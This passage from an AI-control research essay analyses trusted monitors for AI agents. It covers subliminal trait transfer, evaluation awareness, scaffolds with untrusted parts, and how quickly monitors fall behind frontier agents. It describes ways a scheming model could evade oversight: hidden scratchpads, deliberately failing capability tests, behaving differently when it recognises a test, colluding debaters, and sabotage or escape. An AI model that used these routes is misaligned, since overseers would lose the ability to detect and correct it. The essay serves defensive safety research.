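In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several models. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning, though it had never seen the teacher's instruction.

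This matters for monitors because they often learn from rationales that a strong, untrusted model wrote. A reader could check every rationale, find nothing wrong, and approve data that still carried one of that model's traits.

The effect is fragile, however. Cloud and colleagues trained their open-weight students with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ and learns a small correction:

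W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α controls the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred best at an intermediate rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. A love of dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains those results.

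The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, using the best result across LoRA ranks from 2 to 256. The untrained model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
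|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

A student model that named wolves almost every time under one prompt hardly ever did so under another. Traits showed most strongly under the prompt used in training, which is also the prompt developers normally run a monitor with. Developers should therefore test a monitor's safety under its working prompt, because a test under a different prompt could miss a trait that affects every real check.

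Developers can also reduce the risk through their choice of training data. The deliberative monitors learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most started from other companies' open-weight models and so didn't share a base model with their teacher. Kutasov and colleagues had people write the monitoring responses for GPT-4o. Human writing can't pass on a teacher model's traits this way, but it contains human errors and is expensive. A cheaper option is to train the monitor to give only a score, using labels from a program that checks whether the agent completed its side task. The monitor then has no teacher's prose to imitate, but it also loses the practice in weighing evidence that rationales provide.

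So far, students in these experiments have picked up tastes such as a love of wolves, which wouldn't make a weak student capable of scheming. A monitor could still inherit a habit of leniency and miss harmful cases without planning to. Ordinary tests with known answers should reveal such a habit, because a model that can't scheme can't deliberately act stricter in tests than in use.

### Reasoning over more than one forward pass

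Shlegeris assumed that a scheming model would have to plan within a single forward pass, because overseers could read anything it wrote down. A test of what the model can do in one pass would then apply no matter how long the model reasoned.

A commenter objected that a model trained by reinforcement learning could learn to spread its planning over many passes. Each pass produces a token that all later passes can read, so the text serves as memory. The model could develop a plan too long for one pass over several hundred passes if it recorded the intermediate steps in a form that people didn't recognise. The commenter accepted Shlegeris's claim for models trained only to predict text and for models at GPT-4's level, but was unsure it would hold for frontier models even a year later.

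Shlegeris agreed that the claim holds only if models have no secret scratchpads, meaning places to store reasoning that overseers can't read. Otherwise, he wrote, developers face the usual problem with capability tests. They would have to test the model with the best prompts and tools they can find, and could never be certain that better ones don't exist.

Longer reasoning therefore leaves the inability argument intact only if complex planning has to pass through the written text and overseers can understand that text. METR examined the first condition in its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning and obtained information about their architecture. It concluded that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, and that none of the companies' best models could do long serial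 reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, without a chain of thought.

The architectural evidence is more useful here than benchmark scores because a model's architecture limits what it can do under any prompt, while a score only measures what it did under one set of prompts. The same limit should apply to smaller models of the same design. It is weaker for looped designs such as GPT-6 Astra's, which can do more serial work before producing each token. A developer choosing a trusted monitor can avoid looped designs, but may have fewer models to choose from if they become common.

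For the second condition, Emmons and colleagues scored the reasoning of five models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. They left out wrong answers because confusion makes a model's reasoning harder to follow, so the scores would have reflected ability as well as transparency. Legibility was at least 97% for every model, and coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the lapses were small, but GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave an answer that didn't appear in its reasoning. Google DeepMind used the same measures on Gemini 3 Pro and found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. These figures describe models behaving normally, and Emmons and colleagues warn that such figures can't replace tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring.

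Training a monitor can make its reasoning weaker evidence about the monitor itself. In its assessment, METR was more willing to rely on the models' reasoning because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained it to look legible. The deliberative method does train how the reasoning looks, since a judge selects rationales that cite evidence and seriously consider both explanations, and the monitor learns to write more like them. The monitor may then write a well-presented rationale that doesn't reflect how it reached its score. Storf and colleagues rewarded only the final score, which puts less pressure on the reasoning.

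Whichever method a developer uses, it should run the inability tests with at least as much reasoning as the monitor will have in use. A monitor that stays below the trust ceiling when it writes 500 tokens per transcript might exceed that ceiling when it writes 50,000.

### Scaffolds with untrusted parts

Scaffolding raises the same problem for combinations of models. An extractor and an evaluator might each fail every test of situational awareness, but together have more memory and more steps than either had in testing. Google DeepMind says it tries to use suitable scaffolding and computation in its tests, to cover systems that people are likely to build with a model. But Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company's inability argument covered only the language model or also scaffolds, long-term memory and tools.

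Some arrangements need less extra testing because they give the models no way to pass a plan to one another. For example, several copies of a monitor can score the same transcript separately while a program averages the scores. An extractor that writes to an evaluator could pass it a plan, and a monitor that keeps notes between transcripts could pass one to its later runs. Shlegeris suggested measuring how well models play coordination games and assuming no more coordination between copies than the results support. A developer could use the same measurement to decide how much to let its trusted models write to each other.

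Trusted parts also don't guarantee a trustworthy result when an untrusted model supplies some of the input. Inability tests show that a monitor isn't working against the developer, but not that other models can't mislead it. This is already true of the simplest monitor, because the untrusted agent wrote most of the transcript it reads. Scaffolds differ in how much further they depend on untrusted models:

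| What the trusted model receives | Who produces it | What an untrusted source could do |
|---|---|---|
| Several of its own judgements to average | Trusted model | Nothing beyond the transcript |
| A task contract | Trusted model that reads only the user's request | Nothing beyond the transcript |
| Excerpts chosen by a stronger model | Untrusted model | Leave out the important step |
| Arguments in a debate | Untrusted models | Leave out evidence and argue for a false conclusion |

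A developer can narrow these openings by having an untrusted extractor return only step numbers and letting an ordinary program copy those steps from the transcript. The extractor could still leave things out, but it couldn't reword the evidence or add comments. Adding some randomly chosen steps would give the evaluator a chance to catch omissions, although a small sample would usually miss a single harmful step in a long transcript. Shlegeris also proposed placing a trusted model between untrusted ones to redact information they don't need. A trusted model could protect the evaluator in the same way if it can tell evidence from persuasion.

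Debate is the hardest case. It is mainly useful when the judge can't check every argument alone, so the developer has to trust the debaters to expose each other's bad arguments. But two copies of one model may share an interest in the same wrong verdict.

### When models recognise a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. That assumption weakens as models develop evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

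Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of the scenarios in a safety test, but always behaves well in those it recognises as tests. If it recognised 2% of the scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour in situations like these could be as high as 5%. If it recognised 20.6%, the true rate could be as high as 23.6%, even though the measured rate is still 3%.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of its simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a red-teaming system ran them. Gemini models that recognised a scenario as a test usually acted more safely, but sometimes they misbehaved because they recognised it. A model might, for instance, treat the scenario as a puzzle whose intended solution is to break the rules. A measured rate can therefore be too high or too low, and the 23.6% in the example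 would no longer be a firm upper limit.

Inability tests have a different weakness. A model that fails a test of stealth may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. The fine-tuning in Shlegeris's quiz guards against this, but Balesni and colleagues doubted that it would work for multi-step tests, and Google DeepMind's tests are multi-step.

Test results are easier to trust for weak models, because a model that can't recognise a test can't fail it deliberately. A developer could check whether a monitor can recognise tests by fine-tuning a copy of it to tell test transcripts from real ones. If the copy still did no better than chance, the original's low scores on other tests would be much more convincing evidence that it lacks the abilities they measure.

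Training a model to monitor could take that advantage away. A good monitor notices details in a transcript that don't quite make sense, such as a log entry that doesn't fit the task or an explanation that is too convenient. Test transcripts, especially synthetic ones, contain oddities too, so a model that learns to spot them may also learn to recognize when it is being tested. The developer could easily measure this overlap by running the test-recognition check before and after each round of training. If the score rises along with detection, the developer could use real transcripts for the next round of safety tests.

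## Whether the gains keep pace with the frontier

A monitor improved by a remedy today can still fall behind by next year, because the agents it watches keep improving. Unless the developer can repeat the gain, how long it lasts depends on its size and on how fast frontier models advance.

### How much time a gain buys

The ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's gives a rough guide to how much the monitor will miss. If the agent's horizon doubles every D months, it will be 2^(t/D) times as long after t months. Suppose a remedy makes the monitor perform as though its own horizon were k times longer. The ratio falls by a factor of k, then climbs back to its old value when 2^(t/D) = k. The remedy therefore buys

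delay = D × log₂(k).

The table gives the delay for three doubling times. Its last column shows how much the monitor's effective horizon would have to grow each year to keep the ratio constant.

| Agent's horizon doubles every | Delay if k = 2 | Delay if k = 4 | Delay if k = 16 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 8 times |
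| 89 days | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 11.7 months | 17 times |

After the delay, the monitor is still better than it would have been without the remedy, but it misses as much as it did before the developer applied it. Making the remedy four times as strong (k = 16 instead of 4) only doubles the delay.

These values of k are invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of k for any monitor. Studies report how many more harmful cases a monitor catches, but that figure alone can't be converted into a horizon. To measure k, researchers could run the strengthened monitor and several ordinary ones with known horizons on the same transcripts. If a monitor with a half-hour horizon caught as many harmful cases after training as an ordinary monitor with a two-hour horizon, k would be 4.

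### How fast the frontier is moving

In METR's original data, the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). With a larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

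Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the frontier with an index that combines many benchmarks. It reports that the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian trade-press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

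*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. These figures agree with the direct estimates but aren't independent evidence, because the rule comes from the same models whose horizons METR measured. Four months is a reasonable working figure for the doubling time in late 2026.

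The horizons are much less certain than the doubling time. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The uncertainty is large even below that level. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model's horizon could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 66 times that of a monitor with a one-hour horizon. That range covers almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate.

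Some of the uncertainty comes from the human times that define the scale. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. These errors should therefore have little effect on the delay formula, which uses only the doubling time. An error that scales every horizon equally also cancels out of the ratio. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and such a difference could also change the doubling time.

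A more serious problem for the formula is that equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A weak monitor that advances from 5 to 20 minutes has k = 4 but may have gained very little ability, while one that advances from 1 to 4 hours has the same k and has gained a lot.

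Frontier progress may also be speeding up. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, estimates that the company's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the whole frontier sped up that much, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, and the hypothetical remedy with k = 4 would offset about four months of progress instead of eight.

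Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and Epoch AI's linear trend shows no such acceleration among public models. But the evidence on both sides is incomplete. Public indexes leave out Anthropic's strongest internal models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later that month, describes public models' capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

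Naam mainly argues that all these trends overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If agents improve more slowly at the work a monitor reads than on benchmarks, any gain in monitoring lasts longer.

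Some of OpenAI's own figures suggest faster growth, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half that length, so at these lower success rates, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. The comparison is rough because, according to the Russian report, OpenAI warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

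### Which gains a developer can repeat

A developer can retrain a monitor for every new agent, but to keep pace, each round has to add as much as the frontier has gained since the last one. If the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, a developer that retrains once a year has to double the monitor's effective horizon three times in each round. Suppose the first round multiplies the effective horizon by k = 4, which is two doublings, and each later round adds half as many doublings as the one before. The total then approaches four doublings however often the developer retrains, which offsets at most 16 months of frontier progress.

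Diminishing returns of this kind are likely if training mostly brings out ability the model already has, as the comparison with a well-chosen prompt suggested. Retraining the monitor on a new agent's work could still recover some of the performance it lost when the agent changed.

Scaffolding is easier to carry over. A program that compares an agent's actions with the user's request can do the same for next year's agent without extra work. But the factor k by which it multiplies the monitor's effective horizon stays roughly the same from year to year, so it delays the decline only once. The developer would have to keep inventing better scaffolds to keep gaining.

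Longer reasoning is available to the agent as well. If it multiplies the monitor's horizon by k_m and the agent's by k_a, the delay becomes

delay = D × log₂(k_m / k_a).

With k_m = 4 and k_a = 3, a four-month doubling time leaves a delay of only 1.7 months. If the two factors are equal, there is no delay. Measured horizons already include the reasoning that agents did in METR's tests, so k_a should count only reasoning beyond that, or the developer would subtract the same gain twice. The comparison is more favourable when the agent's reasoning is visible, since OpenAI found that agents become easier to monitor when they reason for longer.

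Untrusted monitoring is the only remedy that brings a new gain with every release, because the developer can use the newest model as the monitor. But the developer has to repeat its honesty tests on each new monitor.

### What monitoring costs

The developer's budget also limits how much it can strengthen a monitor. Monitoring as a share of the agent's computation is roughly

share = passes × relative cost per token × tokens per pass,

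where the cost of a token is relative to the agent's, and the last term is the number of tokens the monitor handles for each token the agent does. Suppose a weak monitor costs one twentieth as much per token as the agent and handles as many tokens. One pass over everything then costs 5% of the agent's computation, and four passes cost 20%. For the same 20%, a monitor as expensive as the agent could cover only a fifth of the work.

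OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% for its newest monitoring system, which is built around strong models, is the clearest published one. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, and that the top tenth used at least $23,000. If monitoring added 20% to those bills, it would cost about $480 a day for the median researcher and $4,600 or more for the heaviest users. This is only an illustration, since the spending is calculated at OpenAI's public prices and the 20% refers to computation.

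A monitor given a fixed share of the agent's computation can do only a fixed amount of monitoring per unit of work. Keeping pace by using more computation per transcript would soon require a much larger share. Suppose each doubling of the monitor's effective horizon takes twice as much computation, which is probably optimistic because the gains from repeated judgements level off quickly. If the horizon has to double every four months, a monitor that starts at 5% of the agent's computation would need 40% after one year and 320% after two.

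Growth in computing capacity wouldn't necessarily help monitoring keep pace, because developers can use it to run more agents, which also need monitoring. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's researchers have already gone from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day. As the number of agents grows, a cheap trusted monitor that can read everything becomes more valuable, even if it misses a good deal.

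### Certifying each link in time

In a chain of trusted models, the gain repeats if the developer certifies each new overseer before the frontier moves too far ahead. If frontier capability doubles every D months and each overseer is r times as capable as the last, the developer has D × log₂(r) months to certify each one. The table gives this time in weeks.

| Increase per link (r) | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
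|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 18 weeks | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2 times | 30 weeks | 17 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 4 times | 61 weeks | 35 weeks | 25 weeks |

Larger steps allow more time, but each overseer then has to judge a model further above its own level. Pressure for speed therefore makes it harder to keep the steps small, which is what makes a chain attractive. The tests for one link can start early, but the model that runs them has to be trustworthy first, so adding staff doesn't let a developer certify all the links at once.

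Nobody has a reliable way to certify that a capable model is honest, so nobody knows how long it would take. Capability tests give a low figure for comparison. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, including about 1,000 runs and human review of suspected cheating. Its assessment of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That project examined how much AI was speeding up research and did not certify any model, but it gives an idea of how long an in-depth outside review takes. An 11-week certification would be slightly too slow for steps of 1.5 times with a four-month doubling time, but fast enough for steps of 2 times even with an 89-day doubling time.

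The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the top position on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.3 in seven weeks. A chain that included every record-setting model would therefore have very small steps and very little time for each.

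That comparison sets too strict a standard for a single developer, which has to certify only its own models and can skip some. In Epoch AI's list of record-setters, OpenAI's o1-mini, o1 and o3 came out 14 and 17 weeks apart, which would have left time for an 11-week review. But a developer needs an overseer ready when its staff start using the next model, which can be long before the public gets it, and internal models may come faster. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026.

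A developer can also give itself more time by holding back a new agent until the next overseer is ready, since the relevant D is the doubling time of the agents it actually runs. Competition makes waiting harder, especially if AI speeds up research. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that as models build better models faster, there is less time to verify each new model before it starts helping to build the next. Using AI to automate certification would save time, but the developer would then have to trust the models doing the certifying.

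### Replacing trusted models with newer small ones

The trust ceiling limits a monitor's ability to scheme, and the developer can switch to a better model that stays under it. A small model released next year might read code better, handle longer transcripts and cost less than today's trusted model while being no more able to scheme. Replacing trusted models this way would give a recurring gain without a chain of certifications, since each new model would pass the inability tests on its own.

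Whether this closes the gap depends on how quickly monitoring improves at a fixed level of scheming ability. If the best monitor below the ceiling doubles its effective horizon every M months, and M is longer than D, the ratio still doubles every

1 / (1/D − 1/M) months.

With D = 4 and M = 8, the ratio doubles every eight months instead of every four, so replacement would halve the speed at which the monitor falls behind. Monitoring below the ceiling would have to improve as fast as the frontier to stop the decline.

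Small models improve quickly. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a second-hand source, Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities have historically reached consumer hardware within about 12 months. If small models followed a year behind and the developer could use each new one, the ratio would settle at about 8 with a doubling time of four months. But a small model with last year's frontier capabilities may also have last year's frontier ability to scheme, so being small doesn't keep it below the ceiling. Newer models may also know more about their own situation than older models of similar general ability, because their training data contain more writing about how companies deploy and monitor AI.

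Testing this would require small models released over several years. Researchers would measure how many harmful cases each model catches from the same agent at the same false positive rate, then fine-tune the model and test its situational awareness and stealth. Replacing older monitors with newer ones works if newer models monitor better than older ones with the same scores on those two tests. If monitoring ability rises together with situational awareness and stealth, each generation's best monitor will exceed the ceiling on those scores, and the developer will have to keep the older one.

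### Harms that stay equally easy to detect

A monitor falling further behind the frontier matters less for harms that don't become harder to detect as agents improve. If recognising such a harm takes a fixed level of skill, a monitor above that level can keep detecting it in any number of new agents. The delay formula doesn't apply to these harms, because growth in the agent's general horizon doesn't affect the monitor's miss rate for them.

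Some harms may work this way because they have to leave evidence. METR distinguishes sabotage that must produce a particular state in the environment, such as extra access rights, from reasoning that leaves no visible trace. For the first kind, a perfect monitor could in principle always tell from the record whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-5 came close to this on METR's clearer side tasks, and the few runs it missed scored just below the threshold for flagging. But a monitor that strong may be above the trust ceiling, so the result doesn't show that a trusted model could do the same.

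The oversight games suggest that an agent's advantage can level off, since stronger models were barely better at defeating oversight in Debate and Wargames. Engels and colleagues changed the rules of Wargames to try to make stronger models better at escaping, but this made no significant difference. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models did not win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers. These results are encouraging for a fixed overseer, but the planted faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, and acting out an escape in a simulated company is quite different from escaping.

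To rely on a threshold, a developer would need to test several generations of agents, each trained or prompted to do its best, with the same monitor and the same kind of harm. The miss rate should stay flat across generations. Such a test needs more data than METR's early experiment had. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 5% from one of 10% requires about 430 harmful runs per generation. The developer could also track how far the monitor's scores for harmful runs lie above the flagging threshold. If that margin shrinks from one generation to the next, the monitor is getting worse at detecting harm, even if it doesn't yet miss more cases.

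The monitor would also have to pass the inability tests at the skill level the harm requires. This seems easiest for plain violations, such as an agent contacting a server that its task doesn't allow. It seems hardest for sabotaged research, because the monitor has to understand the work to notice a problem, and the work gets harder to understand with every generation of agents.
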